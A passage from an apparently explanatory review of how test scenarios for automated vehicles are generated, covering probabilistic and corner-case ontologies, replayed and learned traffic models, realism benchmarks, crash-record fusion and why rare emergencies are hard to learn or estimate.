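An ontology lists the kinds of scene and the tests estimate each f, but the values of p need another source. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, points out that an ordinary ontology cannot express that summer is warmer than winter, because this is a tendency and not a logical relation.

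Wiesbrock shows the consequences with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs in photographs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. At the actual ratio in Germany, about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%. Both testers could have weighted their results to get this figure, but only if they knew the ratio. Combinatorial test suites have the same weakness.

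Wiesbrock's remedy is to attach probabilities to the ontology. Engineers specify how common each value is and how the values depend on each other, and an algorithm calculates the probabilities of the combinations. The dependencies can greatly change these probabilities. Suppose one junction crossing in 100,000 involves a flood and one in 10,000 involves an officer directing traffic. If the two were independent, they would coincide once in a billion crossings. If officers direct traffic at half of all flooded junctions, the two coincide once in 200,000, which is 5,000 times as often.

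Wiesbrock demonstrates the method on automatic trains, whose surroundings are easier to describe than a city street. He argues that even a rough statistical model is better than none, and reports that his earlier experiments support this. For rare emergencies, though, the probabilities are the hardest part to obtain. Drawing tests at their real frequencies also makes emergencies rare in the test suite. If one crossing in 200,000 involved an officer at a flooded junction, a suite of 10,000 crossings would have only about a 5% chance of including one.

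### An ontology for corner cases

*One Ontology to Rule Them All* (Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner, 2022) uses an ontology to simulate corner cases, which are rare and difficult situations. Its categories come from *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021), which sorts corner cases into five levels by how hard they are for a camera system to detect. The ontology has 100 classes and 683 axioms, and most of its classes come from OpenSCENARIO, ASAM's scenario format. A designer describes a scenario in a short script, and programs convert it first into an ontology and then into a file that CARLA can run.

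| Level | What is unusual | Example from Breitenstein and colleagues | Simulated by Bogdoll and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Part or all of the camera image | Glare at the end of a tunnel | Dead pixels |
| Domain | The whole setting | Driving on the left after arriving in Britain | Sudden dense fog |
| Object | An unfamiliar object | A bear in a residential street | A vending machine falling onto the road |
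| Scene | The place or number of familiar objects | A fallen tree, a demonstration | Falling traffic signs, a crowd of running pedestrians |
| Scenario | A sequence of events that is risky, new to the system or both | A person stepping out from behind a trailer | A close cut-in, a cyclist riding erratically in the opposite lane, a pedestrian running in front of the car |

Bogdoll and colleagues produced these eight scenarios and made two more by combining some of them, for example the crowd with the erratic cyclist. All ten ran in the simulator as intended. This shows that one ontology can describe at least one example at every level, and that a vending machine falling onto a road can be simulated without a recording of it.

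However, people thought of all eight scenarios, drawing on published examples, dashcam videos and brainstorming. The programs saved the designers from writing the ontologies and simulation files by hand, but did not find any new emergencies. The work also did not test whether the scenarios reveal faults. The bachelor's thesis behind the paper, *Ontology-based corner case scenario simulation for autonomous driving* (Guneshka, 2022), used an autopilot as the ego vehicle and did not study its behaviour.

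Covering every level is also much easier than covering every emergency. The flooded junction would probably count as a scenario-level case, since the sequence is dangerous and likely to be new to the system. But none of the functions that Bogdoll and colleagues list for designers makes a pedestrian wave or turns a traffic light red. They accept that future scenarios may require changes to the ontology and have published instructions for changing it.

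In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) object to these levels because classifying by example ignores what a particular system has learned. One earlier classification counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, even though BMW and Daimler have systems that drive autonomously only in traffic jams. Schmidt and colleagues instead define a corner case as an observation whose probability is close to zero under the system's training data. By this definition, an ontology cannot identify corner cases without information about the training data. Guneshka had the same problem when choosing an "unknown" object, and chose the vending machine by referring to Cityscapes, a popular set of street images.

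This objection is only partly convincing for testing. A familiar situation can still be dangerous, and an engineer can write a rule that includes knowledge of the danger, for example that children may appear from behind parked cars. Schmidt and colleagues accept that their definition, which applies to one image at a time, does not capture this kind of knowledge.

### Limits of principle and limits of effort

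If someone can describe an emergency, developers can add the concepts the generator lacks, though this sometimes takes considerable effort. Guneshka wanted to put a tree in the road, but could not add one to the simulator in time and used a vending machine instead. AI may reduce this work. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), AI agents generate scenarios from an ontology that describes the system, its requirements and the environment in its operational design domain.

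Engineers can also extend a generator after an incident. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) uses records of real failures to generate scenarios, with settings such as whether there are roadworks. In these tests, a car controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model kept a safe distance from vehicles ahead but often hit traffic cones. If engineers wait for failures, the first one happens on a real road. Experts can instead supply scenarios beforehand. DGITM's came from a working group led by the gendarmerie, which already knew how officers direct traffic.

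An engineer can write an ontology that includes any emergency someone describes, but it does not follow that one usable ontology can include every emergency. An ontology that allowed any object to be anywhere and move in any way would exclude very little, and Bogdoll and colleagues go some way towards this with a class for miscellaneous objects. With an ontology this permissive, however, the tester would have to find the emergencies among a vast number of absurd scenes. Stricter rules make the search manageable but exclude some real events along with the absurd ones.

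Preset rules constrain model-based methods, as Hu and colleagues claim, as long as the rules are fixed, but people can change them. Hu and colleagues' own system also needs constraints. They treat a pedestrian crossing on a motorway as a logical error by the language model, and their system regenerates events that do not fit what came before.

Whether a rule-based generator can produce a combination of events also depends on whether someone has already thought of it. Engineers can easily add a known combination, but they cannot cover every combination of many parameters, let alone every distance and speed between the listed values. They also cannot work out from the rules how often an event happens. To find out how often police officers wave traffic through flooded junctions, for example, they need records or an expert's estimate.

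## How are scenarios generated from recorded driving and crash records?

Recordings provide a count of how often drivers do each thing, which written rules lack. Data-driven methods differ in how closely they follow the recordings. A simulator can replay a recorded drive exactly or with a few values changed. It can also estimate probabilities from many drives and use them to generate new traffic. Methods that depart further from the recordings can produce more unrecorded situations, but it is harder to tell whether those situations would ever occur in real traffic.

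### Replaying a drive, and altering it

In log replay, the simulator moves each background vehicle along the path that a real vehicle took. The software under test drives the ego vehicle, which replaces the car that made the recording. Ding and colleagues report that most autonomous driving companies keep a library of recorded scenarios they consider important. The traffic in a replay is fully realistic, at least at the start.

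Replay is realistic only while the ego vehicle drives much as the recorded car did. Suppose the recorded car was travelling at a steady 30 m/s, with another car 24 metres behind at the same speed. The new software mistakes a plastic bag for an obstacle and brakes at 3 m/s². After four seconds the ego vehicle is 24 metres short of where the recorded car was, and the car behind, still on its recorded path, runs into it, whereas a real driver would have braked. Replay can also hide faults. If a driver in the recording slowed down to let the recorded car in, the replayed car slows at the same moment even if the ego vehicle never indicates. Waymo's *Sim Agents*, the web page of a benchmark for simulated traffic, gives replayed traffic's inability to respond as the reason testers need simulated road users that react.

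Some developers alter the recording before they run it. According to Ding and colleagues, Waymo has randomly varied important parameters to reconstruct more fatal crashes from its data, and Baidu has inserted models of extra vehicles and pedestrians into recorded laser scans of streets. Altering a recording can produce events that are not in the data, such as a cut-in with a gap of 3 metres instead of the recorded 5. But nobody can tell from the recording whether the driver who left 5 metres would have changed lanes at all with less room.

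### Drawing new traffic from measured frequencies

A tester can also generate scenarios from the statistics of the recordings instead of from individual recordings. *Applying Heuristics to Generate Test Cases for Automated Driving Safety Evaluation* does this for recorded cut-ins by fitting a distribution to their parameters and using regression to capture how the parameters depend on each other. The method sets the independent parameters first and derives the rest from them.

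Ignoring such dependencies here would make a dangerous combination look too common, because real drivers mostly avoid pulling in close ahead of a much faster car. In the flooded junction example, ignoring them made the dangerous combination look too rare.

Thal, Henze and colleagues published a search-based method in 2022 that generates test cases for city traffic from real driving data. Hu and colleagues credit it with high coverage, though coverage measured against recordings does not account for situations missing from them.

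Methods like these usually describe one manoeuvre lasting a few seconds. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) wanted an ego vehicle to drive for miles among many background vehicles that behave like ordinary drivers. They called this a naturalistic driving environment.

Feng and colleagues used data from two projects at the University of Michigan. One covered 34.9 million miles driven by 2,842 equipped vehicles in Ann Arbor, including 98 sedans with a full data acquisition system. In the other, 108 randomly chosen drivers used 16 Honda Accords for over 40 days. Ten times a second, the equipment recorded the positions, speeds and accelerations of the vehicles it detected, and their distances from the lane markings. The researchers kept only highway driving in daylight on a dry road,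 at speeds between 20 and 40 m/s. This left 186 million data points and about 14,000 lane changes.

They sorted the data into six kinds of situation: driving freely, following a car, cutting in, and changing lanes with no, one or two vehicles alongside. They also reduced a driver's choices to 33 actions, made up of a left lane change, a right lane change and 31 accelerations from −4 to 2 m/s² in steps of 0.2. For each state, a combination of speeds and distances, they counted how often drivers took each action, which is called the action's exposure frequency. If the data held 10,000 moments in which a car was 30 metres behind another at the same speed, and the driver moved left in 20 of them, a simulated car in that position would move left with a probability of 0.002.

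To start a run, the program places the first car in each lane, drawing its speed from the recorded speeds. It then adds the other cars one by one, drawing each gap and speed difference from the recorded pairs. After that, every background vehicle draws one of the 33 actions each second, all at the same time. The probability of a whole stretch of traffic is a product:

P(x) = P(s(0)) × ∏ₖ ∏ᵢ P(uᵢ(k) | s(k))

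Here s(k) is the state of the traffic at second k, and uᵢ(k) is the action of vehicle i in that second.

The formula contains two simplifications. First, each vehicle chooses independently of the others, so cars on either side of a gap can both move into it in the same second. Second, the choice depends only on the present state, not on what the driver was doing before. If drivers in some state brake hard in one second out of 100, and the state hardly changes, the formula gives three consecutive seconds of hard braking a probability of about one in a million, even though a real driver who has begun an emergency stop usually continues it.

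The list of actions limits background vehicles in this environment to braking at 4 m/s², about half of what a real car can manage on a dry road. The generator therefore cannot produce a full emergency stop by the car ahead. It also cannot produce pedestrians, traffic jams, or anything that happens in the rain or at night. Feng and colleagues say they adopted such restrictions for convenience in their case study, and that the method can include more road users and actions if there is enough data.

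To check the realism, Feng and colleagues simulated about 20,000 kilometres of driving and compared the speeds and gaps with the recorded ones. The distributions were very similar. At the same traffic volume, the Intelligent Driver Model and another standard driver model produced distributions that they call unnatural, because the models have too little randomness. That comparison is less reliable, since other researchers had fitted those models to drivers in Virginia and Shanghai, and the Michigan team did not have the original data. Speeds and gaps also mostly reflect uneventful driving, so matching them is weak evidence that the simulation reproduces dangerous moments realistically.

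Such moments are about as rare in the simulation as on the road. Feng and colleagues drove two different ego vehicles for 2,000 kilometres each in this environment, and neither crashed or met a cut-in that left less than 1.5 seconds of headway. They later estimated that one of the vehicles would crash about once every 513,000 miles, close to the US average for human drivers of one highway crash every 479,000 miles.

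### Models that learn how traffic moves

Counting recorded examples is enough to estimate the probabilities for a car and its nearest neighbours. Each additional road user or road detail multiplies the number of possible states, until most have no recorded examples. A neural network can instead estimate the probabilities by generalising from similar situations, as the Michigan group's later system, NeuralNDE, does.

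Many such models learn from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. It contains more than 480,000 recorded nine-second scenarios, according to *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026). That is at most 1,200 hours of traffic, but each scenario includes the movements of many road users at once.

Some models use transformers, the type of network behind language models. Researchers cut recorded motion into short pieces and compile a vocabulary of typical ones, such as half a second of gentle braking. The network uses the map and everyone's past movements to assign each piece a probability of coming next. For every road user, the simulator picks a piece at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the history and repeats. Because the background vehicles choose again at every step, they can react to the ego vehicle. In principle every piece in the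 vocabulary has some probability, so the model can produce combinations that nobody recorded, though the probabilities it gives them may be badly wrong.

Small errors also build up, because a car that drifts slightly off any recorded path puts the network in an unfamiliar situation, where its next prediction is likely to be worse. Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, note that some developers reduce this problem by including the model's own simulated traffic in its training. They add that models of this type can lose variety, because the most common patterns of movement crowd out the others.

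Diffusion models generate a whole trajectory at once. In Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation*, a trajectory consists of a vehicle's position, heading, speed, throttle, steering and brake at each future moment. During training, a program mixes an example trajectory τ⁰ with random noise ε:

τᵏ = √aₖ · τ⁰ + √(1 − aₖ) · ε

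As k increases, aₖ falls towards zero, until the mixture is almost all noise. The network learns to recover the original from the mixture. To create a new trajectory, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little at each step, taking into account the view from the vehicle's front camera.

Engineers can guide the process as it runs. To get a car that travels at speed v*, Li and colleagues shift its trajectory at every step of the process in the direction that reduces the sum of the squared differences between v* and the car's speed at each moment. Other formulas keep the car on the road or make it avoid the ego vehicle, and reversing the avoidance formula makes it seek a collision. Lu, Zhu and Wang warn that too much guidance produces unrealistic trajectories.

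Lu, Zhu and Wang's model gives each road user four settings, for safety, keeping to the road, speed and acceleration, which it learns from recorded behaviour. Speed and acceleration were easy to control because every trajectory contains information about them. Safety was harder to control because collisions and close encounters are sparse. At first, only road users within fixed danger thresholds counted towards the safety setting, which left out most of the traffic. When they replaced the thresholds with a weight that decreases gradually with distance from danger, the setting had a substantial effect.

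### How researchers score realism

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge is a widely used test of such models. Entrants receive one second of recorded traffic and a map, and must simulate 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The model must treat the ego vehicle separately from all other road users, so that a developer could in principle have new driving software control it. Waymo is not running a formal competition in 2026, but the leaderboards remain active, according to its *Challenges* page.

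For each road user at each moment, Waymo compares what happened with the 32 simulated versions. If 16 of them have nearly the same speed as the real car, the real speed gets a likelihood of about 0.5, and if only two do, about 0.06. Waymo does this for ten features. Four describe motion, three describe interactions such as collisions and time to collision, and three describe how well road users keep to the road and obey traffic lights. The realism score is a weighted average of the likelihoods for these features. Even a perfect simulator would not score 1, because drivers in the same situation do different things and the recording shows only one outcome.

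The leading models now score almost the same. *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) compares nine models, six of which scored between 0.7846 and 0.7865. The paper's own diffusion model, also called AutoWorld, scored highest. All nine models did best on keeping to the road (0.92 for AutoWorld) and worst on the details of motion (0.49 for AutoWorld).

Simulated drivers with a high realism score are not necessarily safe. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compared a transformer trained on 52 days of human driving with drivers that had learned mainly by practising in simulation. The transformer scored higher on realism, 0.755 against 0.725, but crashed more and completed fewer of its tasks. Developers can also train a model to raise its score. *RLFTSim* (2026) uses the realism score as the reward in further training, so some of the recent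 gains may reflect skill at this benchmark. And because the recordings consist almost entirely of safe driving, a model can score well without simulating any crash correctly.

The benchmark also lets the model control the ego vehicle, which other software would control in a real test. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues therefore ran a separate experiment with independent driving software, using another dataset, nuPlan. With a rule-based program driving, the ego vehicle collided with background vehicles at a rate of 10.5%, compared with 34.5% for Nexus, an earlier diffusion model. Background vehicles hit each other at a rate of 8.9%, compared with 22% for Nexus. Real vehicles collide far less often than this over a few seconds, so most of the collisions between background vehicles must be model errors rather than realistic emergencies.

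### Crash records as a second source

Recordings of ordinary traffic contain very few crashes, even when they cover many vehicles. In a student project at the Technical University of Munich, Pavel used a program to search five months of roadside recordings. Among 831,969 vehicles, it found 3,748 standing in a driving lane, 120 breakdowns and one accident. By contrast, TU Dresden (2020) reported that the police database for the German state of Saxony held about 1.7 million accidents from 2004 onwards.

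The database covers every accident in Saxony to which the police were called. It leaves out near misses, in which a driver braked or swerved just in time, because nobody calls the police about them. Near misses would show testers how drivers avoid crashes and how often dangerous situations end without harm. The police also arrive after the crash, so they can record the road, the weather, the people involved and the damage, but they have no measurements of how each vehicle moved in the seconds before impact, which a simulator needs. Bäumler, Lehmann and Prokop, in *Generating Representative Test Scenarios*, describe the choice of source as a conflict between sample quality and depth of information.

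In *Test Scenario Fusion*, Bäumler and Prokop (2024) combined 74 accident scenarios from German police data, which had 269 variables, with 1,648 scenarios from video observation of German traffic, which had 122. They used statistical matching, in which a program finds records in the two sources that agree on the variables they share, and copies the missing values from one to the other. This expanded the data on the 74 accidents to more than 350 variables, including how the vehicles moved. From these data they derived three logical scenarios, which they used to test an automatic emergency-braking system in simulated traffic.

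Matching makes the accidents detailed enough to simulate, but the added movements come from other people. It normally relies on the assumption that if two cases agree on the shared variables, they are also alike in the rest. That is doubtful here, because a driver may have crashed at a junction by approaching it faster than the drivers in the video did. Bäumler and Prokop call the quality of the fusion satisfactory but recommend better and longer video observation. With 74 accidents, they could include only the more common types. Some researchers now use language models to convert the written accounts of crashes in police files into scenarios.

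*Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) presents a method meant to learn what crashes have in common and add it to a model of normal traffic. The method describes the moment around a crash with seven numbers, which give the other vehicle's relative position, heading and speed, and the speeds of both vehicles. A neural network trained only on risky moments compresses these to five. The compressed moments separate clearly into three types, in which the ego vehicle hits something in front, scrapes a vehicle on its left or scrapes one on its right. Automatic grouping placed 99% of the compressed moments in a group dominated by their own type, compared with 58% when it used the original seven numbers.

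In the simulation, a model of normal driving controls the background vehicles. If one of them comes close to a risky configuration, the program adjusts the driving model in up to 30 small steps to reduce the quantity

½‖μ − μₖ‖² − w · log pₖ

where μ is the predicted moment in compressed form, μₖ is the centre of the chosen crash group, pₖ is the estimated probability that the moment belongs to that group, and w is a weight. The small steps are meant to keep the movements close to normal driving. For comparison, Lu, Wang and colleagues used a simpler program that picks the riskiest of the movements the driving model already predicts.

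| Road | Crash type sought | Simpler program: any crash | Simpler program: type sought | New method: any crash | New method: type sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way | Left side | 1.7% | 1.2% | 20.0% | 14.7% |
| One-way | Right side | 2.9% | 0.7% | 15.0% | 11.0% |
| One-way | Front | 4.5% | 1.6% | 7.9% | 0.6% |
| Intersection | Left side | 5.2% | 1.0% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Intersection | Right side | 4.6% | 1.4% | 11.3% | 5.9% |
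| Intersection | Front | 5.6% | 1.2% | 19.3% | 3.5% |

The method caused more crashes than the simpler program in every case. It also usually caused more of the requested type, except for frontal crashes on a one-way road, which it produced less often.

Despite the paper's title, the crashes in these experiments were artificial, and none happened to a human driver. For the one-way road, Lu, Wang and colleagues took cars that were changing lanes in highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, and paired each with a nearby vehicle recorded at a different moment, so that the two appeared to collide. For the intersection, they ran a learned traffic model until its vehicles crashed. They collected 7,000 risky moments of each type on each road, 42,000 in all. Their measure of realism compares the generated crashes with these artificial ones, so it can't show that either set resembles real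 accidents. They leave the use of realistic accident data to future work.

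## Why do models fitted to recorded driving go wrong on rare events?

More recorded miles correct some of these errors but not others. If a recording contains no example of an emergency, a longer recording may contain one. If there are only two or three examples, testers know that the emergency happens but not how often. Some models could not reproduce the emergency even after being fitted to a thousand examples, because their equations cannot represent it.

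### Emergencies missing from the recording

Suppose an emergency happens at random, on average p times per mile. The chance that N recorded miles contain no example of it is then almost exactly

P(no example) = exp(−Np)

Kalra and Paddock used this formula to calculate their mileage figures, and here it is applied to collecting data. The table below includes the sizes of two real datasets. The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study covered about 2 million miles in a year, according to *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026). *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) gives 34.5 million miles for SHRP 2, a much larger American study.

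| Recorded miles | Chance of no example: event once per million miles | Chance of no example: event once per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1 million | 37% | 99% |
| 2 million (100-Car) | 14% | 98% |
| 10 million | 0.005% | 90% |
| 34.5 million (SHRP 2) | practically zero | 71% |

A recording as long as SHRP 2 will almost certainly contain any kind of emergency that happens once in a million miles. But there are many kinds of emergency, and most may be much rarer. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds, each of which happens once in 100 million miles. Together they happen once in 100,000 miles, so a recording of 10 million miles would contain about 100 emergencies, of about 95 kinds. The next emergency on the road would then have a 90% chance of being a kind that isn't in the recording.

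Analysts also have to find the emergencies in a recording. In SHRP 2, a program flagged harsh accelerations, swerves and activations of safety systems, and experts checked the flagged moments on video. If a child stopped at the kerb just in time and the driver didn't notice, the program would have flagged nothing.

### Too few examples to estimate a frequency

If a recording contains k examples of a random event, the relative error of the estimated frequency is about 1/√k. Ten examples give an error of about 32%. Reducing the error to 10% takes 100 examples, or about 100 million miles of driving for an event that happens once every million miles. With a single example, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.025 to 5.6 events, so the highest plausible frequency is about 220 times the lowest.

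Neural networks have the same problem in a less visible form. Developers usually train a traffic model to give high probability to what drivers in the recording did. Suppose drivers in some situation pull out in front of another car once in a million times, but the model puts the figure at once in 10,000. The average penalty per recorded moment, measured in natural logarithms, then rises by

10⁻⁶ · ln(10⁻⁶ / 10⁻⁴) + (1 − 10⁻⁶) · ln((1 − 10⁻⁶) / (1 − 10⁻⁴)) ≈ 0.00009

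A model incurs about the same penalty for a hundredfold error in a dangerous manoeuvre as for overestimating the spread of ordinary speeds by 1%. Training therefore puts little pressure on the network to correct either error.

### Emergencies the model cannot represent

Feng and colleagues' Michigan environment limits braking to 4 m/s², about half of what a real car can manage. This makes a large difference for a vehicle following close behind. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s, 20 metres behind a car at the same speed, and takes one second to react.

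| Braking of the car ahead | Its stopping distance | Braking the ego vehicle needs to avoid a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² (the model's limit) | 112.5 m | 4.4 m/s² |
| 8 m/s² (an emergency stop) | 56 m | 9.7 m/s² |

In the first case, firm braking is enough. In the second, the ego vehicle needs nearly all the grip that dry asphalt offers, and on a wet road it would crash. A tester using this environment would see only the first case.

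If a program limits braking to 4 m/s², even thousands of recorded emergency stops would not teach it to brake harder, because it would have to discard each one or count it as braking at 4 m/s². Sampling rare events more often would not help either, since an event with zero probability is never sampled. Developers can easily raise the limit, but they would still need examples to decide how often drivers brake at 8 m/s².

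### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that rare events make it hard for a neural network to learn at all. They attribute the difficulty to the rarity of dangerous events and the great many variables needed to describe them. They consider the shape of the distribution unimportant, although engineers often speak of a "long tail" of unusual situations.

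A neural network learns in small steps. At each step, a program takes a batch of training examples and calculates how changing the network's parameters would affect its score on each one. The average of these results estimates the gradient, the direction in which the score improves fastest.

Let Y be one example's contribution to this estimate for a single parameter, and ρ the probability that an example is safety-critical. Liu and Feng assume that ordinary examples contribute nothing on average, because their contributions cancel out. A program could then replace Y with zero for every ordinary example and still get the right gradient on average. Their theorem states how much less the estimate would scatter:

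Var(all examples) ≥ (1/ρ) · Var(critical examples only)

The proof takes four lines. Let μ be the true gradient, and let I be 1 for a critical example and 0 for an ordinary one. For a single example,

Var(Y·I) = E[Y²·I] − μ²

= ρ·E[Y²] − μ²

≤ ρ·E[Y²] − ρ·μ²

= ρ·Var(Y)

The second line needs an independence assumption, namely that Y² is on average as large for ordinary examples as for critical ones. The third line holds because ρ is at most 1. Dividing by ρ gives the theorem, and averaging over a batch reduces both variances by the same factor.

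If one example in a million is critical, using all the data instead of only the critical examples makes the variance at least a million times as large. In general, the factor is at least 1/ρ, where ρ is the fraction of examples that are critical. Liu and Feng call this growth exponential because they measure rarity on a logarithmic scale.

Suppose every critical example contributes +1 to the gradient estimate, while ordinary examples contribute +1 or −1 with equal probability. If one example in a million is critical, the true gradient is one millionth. A program that averages over everything needs about a trillion examples before its standard error is as small as the gradient. Setting the ordinary contributions to zero reduces the number needed to about a million. Far fewer would not be enough, because they would probably include no critical example.

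Liu and Feng say that the independence assumption holds approximately at the start of training, when the network's parameters are random. It becomes less plausible later, because ordinary examples contribute little once the network handles ordinary traffic well. If they contributed nothing, ignoring them would bring no benefit. The factor of a million is therefore an idealised result, not a measurement from training.

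They also conclude that the variance of the ordinary estimate grows as events become rarer, provided that the variance of the critical-only estimate does not shrink at a similar rate. In the example above, it does shrink at that rate. The noise from ordinary driving stays the same, while the gradient becomes too small to distinguish from it. Learning is just as hard in either case. Liu and Feng's 2022 draft, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, also mentions this falling signal-to-noise ratio.

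Kalra and Paddock's calculation was about testing a finished vehicle, but the curse of rarity also affects the networks inside the vehicle that recognise objects, predict what others will do and choose a manoeuvre, as well as the networks that generate its test scenarios. The problem gets worse as vehicles become safer, because they have fewer dangerous moments to learn from. Liu and Feng report that existing remedies for unbalanced data in object recognition can handle up to about 1,000 common examples for each rare one, but that the ratio in safety-critical tasks often exceeds a million to one.

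According to the 2022 draft, a network needs data on near misses as well as crashes, so that it can learn which actions prevent a crash. Police records leave out near misses.

Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) applied the idea of ignoring ordinary data in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*. They trained networks to predict failures from data with more than 10,000 harmless examples for each critical one. One network removes the obviously harmless examples, a second classifies the rest, and a final round of training uses only episodes that end in failure. The method outperformed standard ones in simulations of a moon lander and a walking robot. Driving is harder because real crashes are rarer and nobody can produce more of them on demand.

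### NeuralNDE and the Ann Arbor roundabout

In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) set out to simulate traffic that crashes as often as real traffic and in the same ways. They chose a two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor with the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan. Roadside sensors there recorded the position and heading of every vehicle 2.5 times a second.

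*Modeling Naturalistic Driving Environment with High-Resolution Trajectory Data* (Feng, Yan and Liu, 2023) reports that NeuralNDE's training data covered about 17,000 road users at a roundabout over seven hours of a single day. If each drove 150 metres, they covered 2,550 kilometres in total. At the roundabout's real rate of 1.21 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, a recording covering that distance has a 73% chance of containing no crash. The researchers also removed frames with pedestrians, cyclists or trailers because there were too few to learn from, so NeuralNDE cannot generate an emergency involving any of them.

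The behaviour network, one of NeuralNDE's three main parts, is a transformer that uses the last two seconds of every vehicle's movement to predict the next two. It gives a mean and a variance for each future position, and the simulator draws a position at random from that bell curve. During training, a second network learns to distinguish real trajectories from simulated ones, and the behaviour network scores better when the second network cannot do so.

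On its own, the behaviour network produces unrealistically high crash rates. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which consist overwhelmingly of normal driving. They add that other simulators trained to imitate recorded drivers have the same fault.

The conflict critic deals with these excess crashes. At every step, it checks whether any two vehicles would overlap 0.4 seconds later. If so, it either allows the crash, with a set probability that depends on the type of crash, or passes the vehicles to the safety mapping network, which moves them apart.

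Yan and colleagues trained the safety mapping network to imitate a rule they wrote, rather than training it on recorded driving. They placed simulated vehicles at random, and the rule pushed overlapping ones apart along their direction of travel, as if one of them had braked or accelerated. They report that the network reduces the error in the crash rate by several orders of magnitude. NeuralNDE is thus partly model-based, and it depends on a written rule in the situations where recordings provide the least information.

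To set the acceptance probability, Yan and colleagues started with a guess, ran the simulation and corrected the guess:

new probability = old probability × real crash rate / simulated crash rate

For example, if a probability of 0.1 led to 5 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, the next value would be 0.1 × 1.21 / 5 = 0.024. They repeated this until the simulated and real crash rates were close, then adjusted the probability of each type of crash separately. If rear-end collisions made up 40% of simulated crashes but only 20% of real ones, they would halve the probability for that type.

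In about 15,000 hours of simulated traffic, NeuralNDE produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, compared with 1.21 in reality. Much of this agreement comes from calibration, because Yan and colleagues adjusted the system until it matched the site's crash rate. The same is true of the mix of crash types. The results for severity and near misses are better evidence of realism, since the calibration did not target them directly. Simulated injuries were distributed much as in police reports from 2016 to 2020, and the system also reproduced how closely vehicles pass each other. However, severity depends partly on the type of crash, so it is not fully independent of the calibration.

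The conflict critic can only reduce the number of crashes that the behaviour network generates. If the network never generates a certain type of crash, the critic has none to accept, and the formula for that type's probability divides by zero. The method also needs a crash record for the site. Yan and colleagues simulated a second roundabout, in Germany, but reported only its normal traffic. A developer could not calibrate the method for a new junction in the same way until enough crashes had happened there, unless crash statistics from similar junctions were a good substitute.

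*TeraSim* (2025) also relies on outside crash data. It uses records of real safety-critical events to set how often each kind of dangerous behaviour occurs, so that the overall accident rate matches real statistics.

### Can learned models generalise beyond their examples?

Neural networks may not need an example of every emergency, because they can generalise. NeuralNDE partly supports this. Its training data probably contained no crashes, yet its simulated vehicles crash by failing to yield, drifting into the next lane or hitting the car ahead, much as real vehicles did in roadside camera footage. The network can produce these crashes by combining familiar elements, such as a car entering the roundabout and another already circulating.

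Such recombination may cover a large share of crashes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, cite a study in which more than 90% of autonomous vehicles' crashes involved no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. They conclude that testing should not focus only on rare edge cases. But most driving takes place in ordinary conditions, so most crashes could happen there even if unusual conditions were much more dangerous. If 1% of miles were unusual and each was ten times as dangerous as an ordinary mile, unusual miles would account for about 9% of crashes.

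A model fitted to recorded driving can produce rare, high-risk events if something steers it towards them. In *Learning from Risk*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe a system that compresses recorded traffic into a small set of variables and searches for values that produce dangerous scenes, while a language model chooses which risks to aim for. They report that this greatly increases the coverage of high-risk and rare events. Their result casts doubt on their statement that methods which replay or imitate recordings "cannot synthesize unseen long-tail risks", at least as a general claim about models fitted to recordings.

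The frequencies are much less trustworthy. Wang and colleagues penalise collisions during training, so the share of crashes in their model's unguided traffic cannot be used to estimate the real crash rate. In *RADE* (2025), a traffic model with an adjustable level of risk, the share of simulated episodes with a crash rose from 20.6% to 50.6% as the requested risk increased. At the Ann Arbor roundabout's real crash rate, each episode would have to include about 1,900 kilometres of driving for even 20.6% of episodes to have a crash. A tester can use the risk setting to make traffic more or less dangerous, but not to find out how often such traffic occurs. Unwanted crashes are also still common, as the collisions between AutoWorld's background vehicles showed.

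Better networks alone will not solve this, because models that agree on the recorded data can disagree enormously beyond it. Suppose 1 in 100 recorded braking manoeuvres exceeds 3 m/s², 1 in 1,000 exceeds 4 m/s², and the data end there. Three standard curves fit both figures exactly:

| Shape of the curve's upper end | Braking above 8 m/s² |
|---|---|
| Normal (bell curve) | 1 in 2.5 billion |
| Exponential | 1 in 10 million |
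| Power law | 1 in 257,000 |

The highest estimate is almost 10,000 times the lowest, and nothing in the recording supports one over another. A neural network's predictions beyond the data also depend on its design and training. NeuralNDE uses a single bell curve for each predicted position. If half the drivers at a roundabout entrance would wait and half would go, the centre of that curve lies in between, where hardly anyone would drive. Yan and colleagues say that several curves could replace the single one. That would help with common choices like this, but would not show how often drivers do something absent from the data.

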